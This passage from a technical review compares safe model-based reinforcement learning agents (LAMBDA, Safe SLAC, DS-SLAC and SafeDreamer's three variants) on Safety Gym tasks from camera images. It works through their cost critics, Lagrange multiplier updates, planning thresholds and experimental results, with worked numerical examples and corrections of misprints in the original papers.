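A maximum passes gradients only through the rollout that attains it. For each starting state, then, the update to the actor's parameters $\xi$ follows the direction

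$$\nabla_\xi\,\widehat{J}_r^{\,\text{(most optimistic)}}\;-\;\lambda_{k+1}\,\nabla_\xi\,\widehat{J}_c^{\,\text{(most pessimistic)}} ,$$

where the hats mark estimates from imagined rollouts. In the earlier table, model 1 determines how the actor changes in pursuit of reward and model 5 how it changes to avoid cost. Models 2, 3 and 4 have no influence on this update. The description in As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBDA*, the code repository that accompanies the paper, matches this: the agent learns the task from optimistic sequences and safety from pessimistic ones.

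The approach is weak in that it relies on the model's gradients as well as its predictions. A model can predict costs fairly well at the recorded states and still be wrong about how they change with the action. Sampling several models helps to the extent that their gradients differ.

### Results on the six tasks

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the six SG6 tasks, with five random seeds for each. LAMBDA learned from images for 1 to 2 million environment steps. They compared it with constrained agents without a world model, which received the robot's sensor readings and simulated lidar and trained for 10 to 100 million steps. LAMBDA's final policies stayed within the budget of 25 on all six tasks.

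Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is the most instructive comparison because it earned high returns. Each return below is divided by the return that an unconstrained PPO agent earned on the same task.

| | LAMBDA | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images | Robot sensors and lidar |
| Environment steps | 1–2 million | 10–100 million |
| Average normalised return without DoggoGoal1 | about 0.75 | about 0.98 |
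| Budget kept on every task | Yes | No |

LAMBDA's normalised return averages 1.526 over all six tasks, higher than any figure in the table, but it exceeds unconstrained PPO's score of 1 only because of DoggoGoal1. LAMBDA's return on that task is 5.867 and its normalised score is 5.400, which implies a PPO reference return of only about 1.09. The four-legged robot is hard to control, so PPO's return was low, and dividing by it made LAMBDA's score large. DoggoGoal1 contributes 59% of the total behind the average. If LAMBDA had only matched PPO there, its six-task average would have been 0.79.

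The DoggoGoal1 result is impressive because LAMBDA learned to walk and reach goals using images from an onboard camera, without direct readings of the robot's joint angles. But it is weak evidence of how the agent performs on the other five tasks, where its return was typically about a quarter lower than PPO's.

Whether LAMBDA's return of 0.75 within the budget is better than CPO's 0.98 over it depends on what the budget is for. Ray and colleagues proposed a ranking that puts the budget first, which favors LAMBDA. Someone who treats the limit of 25 as a rough guide could reasonably prefer CPO. Caution explains part of LAMBDA's lower return, and the camera may explain some of it too, because it doesn't show some things that lidar detects.

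The LAMBDA slides put its sample efficiency at 5 to 10 times that of the baselines, counting only real interaction. At 12 million simulated steps per episode, a run of a million real steps also involves 12 billion imagined ones. Using more computation to reduce real interaction is attractive on a physical robot, where a collision costs more than computer time, but it may not be in a fast simulator.

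All these budgets apply to the finished policy. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) tested LAMBDA on Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, where the agent needed roughly 1.5 million steps to satisfy the constraints, about as many as CPO. Its pessimism did not prevent a long unsafe period during learning, which the later agents CERL and ActSafe address.

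### What the ablations isolate

As and colleagues first removed only the constraint. The full agent matched the return of this unconstrained version on PointGoal1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1, and came close on PointGoal2, so the constraint reduced return only slightly, if at all, on these tasks. This result also suggests that the agent's shortfall against PPO on these tasks is due more to the camera input and shorter training than to the penalty.

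A second ablation, which As and colleagues call greedy exploitation, replaced the two maxima with averages over the sampled models. This version still uses SWAG and draws five models, but its planning neither favours nor avoids uncertainty. Using the maxima worked better overall. This is the paper's most relevant experiment for judging whether uncertainty estimates are worth having, but it leaves two explanations for the result open.

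As and colleagues' explanation is that the bounds help because the models disagree where the agent is ignorant, which makes the agent careful there. Another possible explanation is that taking the maximum adds a safety margin everywhere, partly through chance, and that any margin would have helped. In the invented example, an agent that averaged over its models and aimed for a budget of 20 instead of 25 would have about the same margin as LAMBDA without using uncertainty at all. If LAMBDA beat that agent, that would be good evidence for the first explanation. The ablation also changed the treatment of reward and cost together, so it doesn't show whether optimism or pessimism helped more.

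The third ablation replaced the trained actor and the critics with online planning over a short horizon, and it did worse than the full agent. Without critics, the planner could not account for goals or hazards beyond that horizon. The result therefore supports the use of critics but does not count against online planning, and SafeDreamer later combined online planning with critics.

### PointPush1 and the transparent box

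LAMBDA failed to learn PointPush1. To push the box to the goal, the robot must drive up close behind it, where the box fills much of the camera's view and hides the goal. LAMBDA stayed within the budget on this task, but a robot can do that fairly easily when it does not solve the task.

To test whether the agent had failed because the box hid the goal, As and colleagues made the box transparent and trained the agent again. This time, LAMBDA learned the task. The physics, reward and learning algorithm were unchanged, so the earlier failure came from what the camera could not see. The lidar agents did not have this problem because obstacles do not block their simulated sensor.

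The robot sees the goal before it reaches the box, so the RSSM's recurrent state could in principle carry the goal's position through the push. But the model learns to retain information only if doing so reduces the training loss on the recorded sequences, which are 50 steps long. An agent that seldom pushes the box to the goal records few sequences in which the goal's hidden position affects the reward. The model therefore has little data from which to learn to retain that position, and without this memory the agent continues to fail.

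Drawing five models does not help when the box hides the goal. All five receive the same obstructed images and the same recordings, so their predictions can agree even when none of them retains the goal's location. The same could happen with a hazard behind the box, and then even the highest of the five cost estimates would be too low.

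## Safe SLAC: constrained learning on latent states without imagined rollouts

LAMBDA's policy learns from futures that its world model predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, an agent that uses its latent model more narrowly. The model turns the images and actions so far into a latent state, which the policy takes as input. The agent does not train on imagined rollouts or search for a plan. Its policy and critics learn from recorded real steps, much as they would without a world model.

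Errors in the model's predictions fifteen steps ahead therefore can't affect the policy directly. But every collision the agent learns from has actually happened in the environment.

### A latent state in two random layers

Safe SLAC extends SLAC (stochastic latent actor-critic), an agent without a safety constraint. SLAC's latent state $z_t$ consists of two layers, $z^1_t$ and $z^2_t$, and both are random. It has no counterpart to the RSSM's deterministic memory $h_t$. Miranda and Bernardino, in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, use the same latent model for a variant of Safe SLAC and write its forecast as

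$$z^1_{t+1}\sim p(z^1_{t+1}\mid z^2_t,a_t),\qquad z^2_{t+1}\sim p(z^2_{t+1}\mid z^1_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t).$$

When the next image $x_{t+1}$ arrives, the model draws the first layer from a posterior $q(z^1_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t)$ instead. It then computes the second layer with the same network as in the forecast. New visual information enters through $z^1$, and the next state depends on the old state only through $z^2$. If the robot has just turned away from an obstacle, $z^2$ has to encode the obstacle's position.

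Using one network for the second layer in both cases also simplifies the training loss. The KL divergence between posterior and forecast covers both layers, but the second-layer factors are identical and cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q(z^1_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t)\;p(z^2_{t+1}\mid z^1_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t)}{p(z^1_{t+1}\mid z^2_t,a_t)\;p(z^2_{t+1}\mid z^1_{t+1},z^2_t,a_t)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z^1_{t+1}\mid\cdot)\,\|\,p(z^1_{t+1}\mid\cdot)\big]\Big].$$

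The variational loss adds this divergence to the prediction errors for image and reward, summed over a short recorded sequence:

$$J_M=\mathbb{E}_{q}\sum_t\Big(-\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t,z_{t+1})+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z^1_{t+1}\mid\cdot)\,\|\,p(z^1_{t+1}\mid\cdot)\big]\Big).$$

Apart from the two layers, this is close to the RSSM loss, with a plain KL term in place of DreamerV3's two weighted ones.

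Hafner and colleagues had found that models with purely random latent states tend to lose information over many steps. Safe SLAC avoids part of this problem because a real image corrects the state after every single-step prediction. Information about things the camera no longer shows can still be lost, because it has to pass through a new random sample at each step.

### Soft actor-critic on latent states

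SLAC learns its behaviour with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that older versions of the policy took. It also rewards randomness in the agent's actions (entropy), which keeps the agent exploring.

The reward critic $Q_r(z_t,a_t)$ predicts the future discounted reward after action $a_t$ in latent state $z_t$. For a recorded step, its target is

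$$\hat Q_r=r_t+\gamma\big(\bar Q_r(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\alpha\ln\pi(a_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1})\big),$$

and training minimises the squared difference between $Q_r(z_t,a_t)$ and this target. The reward $r_t$ comes from the replay buffer, the latents come from the model's reading of the recorded images, and the current policy supplies $a_{t+1}$. The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the critic, which stops the target from shifting at every update. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the randomness bonus.

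This target uses only one real step before relying on the critic's own estimate. It is the $\lambda=0$ case of the TD($\lambda$) formula, whereas a Dreamer-style agent can sum as many as 15 predicted steps first. Information about a collision therefore moves back one step per update, and the critic depends heavily on its earlier estimates.

### Cost in the model, the critic and the policy

Safe SLAC adds cost in three places, starting with the latent model. The cost in these tasks is 0 or 1, so a new head outputs a probability $\hat p_t$ of an unsafe step, and the model treats the cost as a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip with that probability. The loss $J_M$ gains the term

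$$-\,c_t\ln\hat p_t-(1-c_t)\ln(1-\hat p_t).$$

If the robot hits something, the term is 4.6 when the model had given the collision a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 when it had given 90%.

LAMBDA adds up such predictions to estimate the cost of a policy. Safe SLAC has no imagined steps to add up, so it uses the cost head only to shape the latent state. A small hazard at the edge of an image barely affects the reconstruction error, so the latent state could omit it. The cost term trains the model to encode the hazard. The critics' losses cannot do this because they update only the critics.

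The second addition is a cost critic $Q_c(z_t,a_t)$, which learns from recorded costs by a Bellman loss:

$$J_{Q_c}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\Big(Q_c(z_t,a_t)-\big(c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q_c(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

It has the form of the reward critic's loss without the randomness bonus. Finally, the policy minimises

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid z_t)-Q_r(z_t,a_t)+\lambda_c\,Q_c(z_t,a_t)\big],$$

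where $z_t$ comes from replayed experience and the current policy draws $a_t$. To improve the policy, the algorithm differentiates both critics with respect to the action. In LAMBDA this gradient also passes through up to 15 steps of a learned dynamics model. In Safe SLAC it passes through the critics only, so everything the policy learns about danger comes from the slope of $Q_c$.

Miranda and Bernardino's variant illustrates the training schedule. The agent first acts at random for 60,000 environment steps, and the latent model trains on this data for 30,000 updates. The agent then alternates between 100 environment steps and 100 gradient updates. Nothing limits safety cost during the random phase, which makes up 6% of a million-step run.

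### Why the multiplier follows real episodes

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_c$ should rise when the policy exceeds its budget, so the agent needs an estimate of the policy's cost. The cost critic looks like the obvious source, since it can be averaged over any batch of replayed states. Hogewind and colleagues found that the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies. They set the multiplier from the total cost of each real training episode instead:

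$$\lambda_c\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda_c+\eta\Big(\sum_t c_t-d\Big)\Big).$$

Miranda and Bernardino independently had the same problem. When they updated the multiplier from replayed data, learning became very unstable and often ended in an unsafe policy. The only fix they found was to update it from fresh episodes.

(The multiplier loss in the Safe SLAC paper lacks a bracket and a minus sign that its own explanation requires. Miranda and Bernardino print $\lambda_c\sum_t c_t-d$, which has a similar slip: minimising it would lower the multiplier whatever the budget. The code of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has the correct form, $-\lambda_c(J_c-d)$.)

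Small errors are enough to cause a bias of this size. Suppose each target for the cost critic is too low by 0.01. The error carries into the next target, and the critic settles at a value that is too low by $0.01/(1-\gamma_c)$. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, that is a discounted cost of 1, equivalent to a steady 0.01 per decision, or 10 over an episode of 1,000 decisions. With a budget of 25, an agent that relied on this critic would settle at a real cost of 35.

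Policy learning can push the error in this direction. The policy favors actions with low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates, and these actions then appear in the critic's targets. SAC agents commonly counter the equivalent problem for reward, overestimation, by training two critics and using the lower estimate, but using the lower estimate for cost would worsen the underestimation.

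### What real episodes repair, and what they leave

Measuring cost in real episodes also spares Safe SLAC the conversion between discounted and undiscounted cost that LAMBDA needs.

The multiplier $\lambda_c$ also corrects for any error of scale in the cost critic. In an invented example, a robot can drive close to a hazard, with $Q_r=12$ and a true future cost of 4, or take a detour, with $Q_r=11$ and a true cost of 1. With a correct critic, the detour scores higher when $12-4\lambda_c<11-\lambda_c$, or $\lambda_c>1/3$. If the critic's estimates are all half the true cost, the threshold rises to 2/3. As long as real episodes exceed the cost budget, the multiplier keeps rising, so it will eventually reach 2/3. A constant offset is even less of a problem, since it doesn't change which action scores higher.

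The multiplier cannot correct errors about which actions are dangerous. Suppose a policy incurs 20 units of cost per episode from hazards on the ground and 20 from moving obstacles, but the critic predicts cost only from the hazards. The total measured in real episodes is 40, which exceeds a budget of 25, so the multiplier rises. This pushes the policy to avoid hazards until they contribute no more than 5, which may sacrifice a lot of reward, while it keeps hitting moving obstacles as before. If the moving obstacles alone contributed 30, no multiplier would bring the policy within budget, so the multiplier would keep rising and the reward would gradually stop influencing the policy.

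So the agent uses real episodes to measure how much cost it incurs, but it still relies on the biased critic to decide where to reduce that cost. The same split occurs in agents that don't use images. OmniSafe's version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, for example, also reads the episode cost from its log.

An agent with imagined rollouts can in principle raise its Lagrange multiplier as soon as the rollouts predict a violation, but Safe SLAC can raise it only after a real one. A single episode is also a noisy measure of how safe the policy is, because the layout changes every episode. A low learning rate for the multiplier averages out this noise but lets violations continue for longer.

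### Experiments with a budget of 25

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC from images on the six SG6 tasks, with three random seeds per task and the usual budget of 25. They describe its return, constraint satisfaction and computational requirements as competitive with those of existing agents. With only three seeds, chance could have affected the results, especially on the harder tasks.

On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC exceeded the budget. Hogewind and colleagues corrected this by tripling the multiplier's learning rate, from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$. Since changing this one setting was enough, the multiplier had probably been rising too slowly to keep up with the policy. The safe result on this task therefore depends on tuning they did after seeing violations. In a simulator, such tuning only requires another run, but on a real robot the first run would already have caused damage.

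Lagrangian methods in general share this sensitivity. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* explains that a high learning rate or initial value for the multiplier risks low reward, while a low one risks constraint violations.

The Safe SLAC paper gives the default as $2\times10^{-6}$ in its text but $2\times10^{-4}$ in its hyperparameter table, so the exact value is uncertain. The effect of this discrepancy depends on how often the agent updates the multiplier. The table below shows how much the multiplier changes over one 1,000-step episode that exceeds the budget by 50, assuming plain gradient steps that all use this same excess.

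| Learning rate | One update per episode | One update per environment step |
|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 10 |

If the multiplier is updated once per episode, the lower rate would raise it by only 0.1 over a thousand such episodes, a full run of a million steps. If it is updated at every environment step, as in Miranda and Bernardino's algorithm, the higher rate would probably make it large enough to outweigh the reward within a single episode. The figures in the text are at least consistent with each other, because $6\times10^{-6}$ is an increase from $2\times10^{-6}$ but would be a sharp cut from $2\times10^{-4}$. However, an adaptive optimiser, which rescales each step, would change all of these numbers, so anyone reproducing the agent should treat the multiplier rate as unknown and tune it.

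Hogewind and colleagues also examined whether the policy should receive a truncated history of recent images and actions or the latent state as input. Safe SLAC uses the latent state, which can retain information about a hazard that left the view before the truncated history begins, provided the model has learned to keep it. But the meaning of the latent state keeps changing while the model trains, so the policy has to adapt to those changes.

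Neither Safe SLAC nor LAMBDA mastered PointPush1, which shows the limits of that memory. The LAMBDA paper tested a transparent box and traced its agent's failure to the original box hiding the goal.

### Randomness without a measure of ignorance

Safe SLAC trains a single set of weights for its latent model. The model's random latents can represent aleatoric uncertainty, but the agent has no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. In an unexplored corner of a room, the cost critic still predicts a cost, with no indication that the prediction may be unreliable.

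This is less harmful in Safe SLAC than it would be in LAMBDA, because without imagined rollouts the policy has no learned dynamics to exploit. The policy can still exploit mistakes in the cost critic. If the critic wrongly rates the corner as safe, the robot drives in and hits something. The critic can then learn from the collision, which is stored in the replay buffer, but only after it has happened in the real environment.

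Hogewind and colleagues name a distributional cost critic as future work. Such a critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost, where Safe SLAC's predicts only the average. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, use one to control the worst outcomes. A common measure for this is the conditional value at risk,

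$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[C\mid C\ge F^{-1}(1-\beta)\big],$$

the average cost over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the total cost $C$. The policy with nine clean episodes and one that costs 250 meets an average budget of 25, but its CVaR at $\beta=0.1$ is 250.

This still concerns aleatoric uncertainty. A distributional critic uses recorded outcomes to learn how widely cost varies, but it has no outcomes for the corner.

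Miranda and Bernardino built the combination and called it DS-SLAC. Its critic learns quantiles of the future cost, and they had hoped to use the CVaR to set the multiplier. This required updating the multiplier from replayed data, which made learning unstable, so DS-SLAC averages the quantiles into an expected cost and controls only that. Its results over three seeds, with return divided by that of unconstrained PPO, were very uneven.

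| Task | Normalised return | Budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.237 | Kept |
| CarGoal1 | 1.555 | Kept |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.577 | Kept |
| PointGoal2 | 0.014 | Slightly exceeded |

On the last two tasks, DS-SLAC did much worse than Safe SLAC. Miranda and Bernardino suspect that its cost critic came to overestimate cost, so that the cost term dominated the policy's objective. They think the cause may be that DS-SLAC, like Safe SLAC, updates its multiplier from fresh episodes but trains its critic on old ones.

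No experiment in the paper isolates this cause, and an overestimate of scale alone would not explain the result on PointGoal2. If that were the only error, the multiplier would fall once real costs dropped below the budget, and the reward would regain its weight. But on PointGoal2 the cost stayed slightly above the budget while the return was close to zero. A critic whose estimates don't distinguish which actions cause the remaining cost would produce this pattern, because the multiplier would keep rising and the policy would lose reward without becoming safe.

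## SafeDreamer: online search and Lagrangian training in one world model

Unlike Safe SLAC, whose policy never learns from predicted futures, SafeDreamer trains on imagined rollouts, and two of its three variants also search the world model for a plan before every action. It aims for a cost close to zero, whereas LAMBDA and Safe SLAC aimed for 25. Every episode starts in a safe place, so a robot can reach zero cost by standing still. The difficulty is earning reward while keeping the cost that low.

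Huang and colleagues first tested whether planning can achieve this with a perfect model by giving a planner the real simulator on PointGoal1. The planner reached nearly zero cost with a high reward, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier lost reward as its cost fell, and constrained policy optimization earned little reward throughout. A robot with only a camera has no such simulator, so SafeDreamer has to search a learned model, and its safety depends on that model's accuracy.

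### One set of weights, three variants

SafeDreamer adds a cost head and a cost critic to DreamerV3. It trains a single RSSM with one set of weights, rather than an ensemble or a distribution over weights like the one LAMBDA gets from SWAG, so it has no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its caution comes entirely from how it enforces the budget, which differs between variants.

| Variant | How it chooses an action | What holds the cost down |
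|---|---|---|
| OSRP (online safety-reward planning) | Searches over action sequences | A safety test on each plan |
| OSRP-Lag | Searches over action sequences | The same test, plus a Lagrange multiplier on long-term cost |
| BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) | Runs a trained actor once | A Lagrange multiplier while the actor trains |

Costs are rare and vary widely in size, which makes them hard for a critic to learn. SafeDreamer handles this the way DreamerV3 handles rewards. It compresses each target with $\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, splits the result into weights on the two nearest points of a fixed grid, and trains the critic to predict those weights. With grid points at whole numbers, a target of 5 becomes $\ln 6\approx1.79$, with weight 0.21 on 1 and 0.79 on 2. To get a prediction, the agent averages the grid points using the critic's weights and reverses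 the compression.

The cost critic underestimates future cost wherever the outcome is uncertain, because the formula averages the compressed targets before it reverses the logarithm. If a state leads to a future cost of 0 half the time and 20 the other half, the average compressed target is $\tfrac12\ln 21\approx1.52$, which converts back to about 3.6, while the true average is 10. The two Lagrangian variants use this critic, but OSRP does not.

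### The constrained cross-entropy method

The online variants search with the constrained cross-entropy method, which Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu introduced in 2018. It extends cross-entropy search, which PlaNet uses, to problems with a cost limit. The version in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) samples policy parameters. It ranks candidates by the number of constraints they violate, then by the size of the violation, and considers reward only once enough candidates violate none. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the method to sequences of actions, and OSRP is close to that version. OSRP works as follows at each decision.

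1. Encode the latest image into a latent state.
2. Start with a broad Gaussian distribution for each of the next 15 actions.
3. Draw 500 action sequences and roll each one forward in the world model.
4. Predict the reward of each sequence, using the reward critic for everything after the last step, and its cost over the 15 steps, using the cost head alone.
5. Set aside the sequences that pass the safety test.
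6. If enough of them pass, rank those by reward. If too few pass, rank all 500 by cost, lowest first.
7. Refit the mean and standard deviation of each action to the top-ranked sequences.
8. After six rounds of steps 3 to 7, draw one sequence from the final distribution and execute its first action.

Suppose, in an invented round, that the planner has six candidate plans and accepts a plan as safe if its predicted cost is below 0.03. It ranks plans by reward only if at least three are safe, then refits to the best two.

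| Plan | First steering action | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 9 | 0.90 | No |
| B | 0.6 | 7 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.05 | No |
| D | 0.2 | 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| E | 0.4 | 4 | 0.02 | Yes |
| F | −0.9 | 1 | 0.00 | Yes |

Four plans pass, so the planner ranks them by reward and keeps B and D. The steering distribution for the next round has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Plan A has the highest reward but is excluded because it failed the test. If only B and F had passed, the planner would have ranked all six plans by cost and kept B and F, even though F has the lowest reward. This fallback is useful when the robot is already inside a hazard, because every plan then fails the test and the planner looks for the way out with the least further cost.

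Fitting one Gaussian to the best plans can fail when there are two good routes. If B passed a hazard on the left and D passed it on the right, their mean would lead straight into it. Later rounds sample new plans around that mean and discard those that hit the hazard, so the distribution normally shifts to one side. But the planner doesn't test the final sequence it draws for safety. If the distribution is still wide after six rounds, the robot may execute the first action of a plan that would have failed the safety test.

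The search takes a lot of computation. For each decision, it runs six rounds of 500 sequences of 15 steps, or 45,000 predicted steps. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps contains 250 decisions and about 11 million predicted steps. LAMBDA predicts about as many steps per episode, but only during training, while OSRP has to keep searching for as long as the robot operates.

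### How a budget of 2 becomes a threshold of 0.03

The budget applies to a whole episode, and a plan covers only 15 decisions. OSRP bridges the gap by assuming that cost continues at the same rate. Writing $\widehat C_H$ for the cost predicted over a horizon of $H$ decisions and $L$ for the episode length, a plan passes if

$$\frac{\widehat C_H}{H}\,L< d,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \widehat C_H<\frac{dH}{L}.$$

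With a budget of 2, a horizon of 15 and an episode length of 1,000, the threshold is 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. A plan fails if the model gives it a 3% chance of a single unsafe step. ($\widehat C_H$ also discounts later costs, but over 15 steps at $\gamma=0.997$ this changes the total by only about 2%.)

Each action is repeated for four simulator steps, so a horizon of 15 decisions spans 60 steps and a 1,000-step episode has 250 decisions. If $L$ counts decisions, then $L=250$ and the threshold is 0.12.

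Huang and colleagues call $L$ the episode length without giving its unit. Their training algorithm chooses one action for each of $L$ steps, which suggests 250, but their stated test episode length is 1,000. A related planner in the OmniSafe library multiplies by a fixed 1,000. If the recorded cost of a decision is the sum over its four simulator steps, 250 is correct. Using 1,000 would then overstate the episode's cost fourfold, and the planner would enforce a budget of 0.5 instead of 2.

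With either length, the test is much stricter than the constraint it stands in for. Suppose a shortcut crosses the edge of a hazard for one simulator step. An agent that takes it once per episode and is otherwise safe has an episode cost of 1, half the budget. But the test scales the predicted cost of 1 up to 67, or to 17 with $L=250$, and rejects the plan. OSRP therefore can't reserve violations for where they would earn the most reward, so it gives up some reward that the CMDP permits. This helps explain why an agent with a nominal budget of 2 ends up with a cost near zero.

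It also explains why Huang and colleagues did not set the budget to zero. A learned cost head seldom outputs exactly zero, even in a safe state. If it predicts 0.001 per decision in an empty part of the room, the total over the horizon is 0.015, so the plan passes at a budget of 2 but fails at a budget of zero, as does every other plan. The planner would then rank plans by cost alone at every decision. Huang and colleagues report that online planning with a zero budget becomes too conservative to converge. The budget of 2 therefore serves partly as a tolerance for false alarms of up to 0.002 per decision, or 0.008 with $L=250$.

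For tasks with sensor readings instead of images, SafeDreamer sets the cost budget to zero. In these tasks the agent computes cost from the reconstructed observation instead of using the cost head, which avoids the cost head's small positive errors.

### Searching a model that may be wrong

A search over 500 plans can also find dangerous plans that the model misclassifies as safe. If the model misclassifies one in a hundred dangerous plans, about five out of 500 dangerous plans will pass, and drawing more samples will let more through. The planner then ranks them by reward along with the plans that really are safe. A route through a hazard is often shorter than the route around it, so the wrongly accepted plans may well rank highest.

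Replanning every four simulator steps limits the damage, because if the next image shows the hazard, the next search takes it into account. Replanning does not help with hazards that stay out of view until the robot hits them.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model's accuracy with videos in which it receives 25 frames and then predicts the next 45 from the actions alone. One predicted video from PointPush2 shows crates that had not yet come into view, which they take as a sign of predictive ability. But layouts change every episode, so a model can only guess where an unseen crate is. A second model trained on the same data might place it elsewhere, and an agent with one set of weights cannot detect that disagreement.

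The search itself would work with several models. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of networks and accounted for it when optimising the plan. Their agent learned in Safety Gym with far fewer violations than the baselines. OmniSafe's planner also rolls each plan forward several times across an ensemble, then takes the highest predicted cost at every step and adds up these maxima. If one rollout predicts costs of 0 and 1 over two steps and another predicts 1 and 0, the result is 2, although neither rollout's total exceeds 1. LAMBDA's maximum over whole rollouts would give 1.

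Using five RSSMs would increase SafeDreamer's search from 45,000 to 225,000 predicted steps per decision and require more training. Huang and colleagues did not test such a version, so their experiments don't show how much safety it would add.

### OSRP-Lag: cost beyond the search window

The safety test ignores everything after the fifteenth decision. A fast robot may be on a course that is safe for 60 simulator steps and leaves no room to brake on the 61st. OSRP-Lag tries to avoid such plans by changing how the planner ranks the ones that pass. In place of predicted reward alone, it uses

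$$\widehat J_r-\lambda_c\,\widehat J_c ,$$

where $\widehat J_c$ is the TD($\lambda$) estimate of cost and includes the cost critic's view of what happens after the plan ends.

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_c$ follows the cost of real episodes, as in Safe SLAC, but with a different update rule. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, start from an observation about control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and such controllers tend to overshoot. When cost finally falls below the budget, the multiplier still carries the sum of all earlier violations. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost. For episode $k$, with $J_c^k$ as its cost,

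$$P_k=J_c^k-d,\qquad I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+P_k),\qquad D_k=\max(0,\,J_c^k-J_c^{k-1}),$$

$$\lambda_c=\max\big(0,\;K_PP_k+K_II_k+K_DD_k\big).$$

(The listing in the SafeDreamer paper adds $D_k$ to the integral in place of $P_k$. The integral could then never fall, so this is probably a misprint.)

SafeDreamer sets $K_P=0.1$ and $K_I=K_D=0.01$, and caps the multiplier at 0.1. The table shows the calculation for three invented episodes with a budget of 2. The episode before them had a cost of exactly 2.

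| Episode cost | $P$ | $I$ | $D$ | Weighted sum | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −1 | 6 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

With these settings, the controller behaves almost like a switch, because one unit of cost over the budget is enough to raise the multiplier to its cap, and a single episode below budget can bring it back to zero. Huang and colleagues' published command for running a trained OSRP-Lag agent starts the multiplier at 0.1, its maximum. They advise retuning the three coefficients and the initial multiplier for other tasks.

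In the online variants, the cost critic learns from imagined rollouts of an actor trained only for reward and randomness. It therefore estimates the future cost if a policy that ignores cost took over after 15 careful decisions. In a crowded room, that policy would soon hit something from almost anywhere, so the critic can make safe plans look dangerous. This opposes the logarithm effect, and no experiment measures which is larger.

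The reward critic has a similar flaw, which also affects OSRP. It scores the end of a plan by the reward that an actor that ignores safety could collect from there. A position just before a hazard may score highly because that actor would drive straight through. When the robot gets there, the safety test will reject that route, and the robot may have to turn back or wait.

### BSRP-Lag: a safe actor without a search

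BSRP-Lag drops the search and trains an actor that already accounts for cost. The actor practises on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, and its parameters $\xi$ minimise

$$\mathcal L(\xi)=-\sum_t\Big(R^\lambda_t+\eta\,\mathrm H[\pi_\xi]-\Psi\Big).$$

Here $R^\lambda_t$ is the TD($\lambda$) estimate of reward, $\mathrm H$ is a bonus for randomness with weight $\eta$, and $\Psi$ is the augmented Lagrangian penalty that LAMBDA uses. (The paper prints the last two terms with the opposite signs, which contradicts its description of the loss.) When the robot acts, it runs the actor once, without OSRP's 45,000 predicted steps.

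Two details make the penalty severe. The first is the coefficient $\mu$, which sets how far the multiplier moves at each update. SafeDreamer keeps $\mu$ at 1 or above and lets it grow only negligibly, so each update changes the multiplier by the full amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget. If the predicted cost is 5 and the budget is 2, the multiplier jumps from its initial 0.01 to 3.01 in one update. In OSRP-Lag, the multiplier cannot exceed 0.1.

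The other detail is how the agent calculates the cost it compares with the budget. Huang and colleagues found that BSRP-Lag came closer to zero cost when they summed the cost estimates of all the states in a rollout than when they averaged them. If cost arrives at a steady rate of $r$ per decision, each estimate is about $r/(1-0.997)\approx333r$, and the sum over 15 states is about $5{,}000r$. Keeping this sum under the nominal budget of 2 requires $r<0.0004$, or a cost of about 0.1 per episode of 250 decisions, whereas averaging would allow about 1.5. This stricter effective budget may account for part of the 94.3% reduction in cost that Huang and colleagues report relative to LAMBDA.

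Unlike Safe SLAC and OSRP-Lag, BSRP-Lag sets its multiplier from predicted costs alone, without checking it against real episodes. Hogewind and colleagues had found this unworkable in Safe SLAC because its cost critic was biased. Imagined rollouts may help, since each target contains up to 15 predicted costs before the critic's estimate is used, while Safe SLAC's contains one recorded cost. The 20-fold margin may help just as much, because an agent that aims for 0.1 can underestimate its cost by a large factor and still finish below 2.

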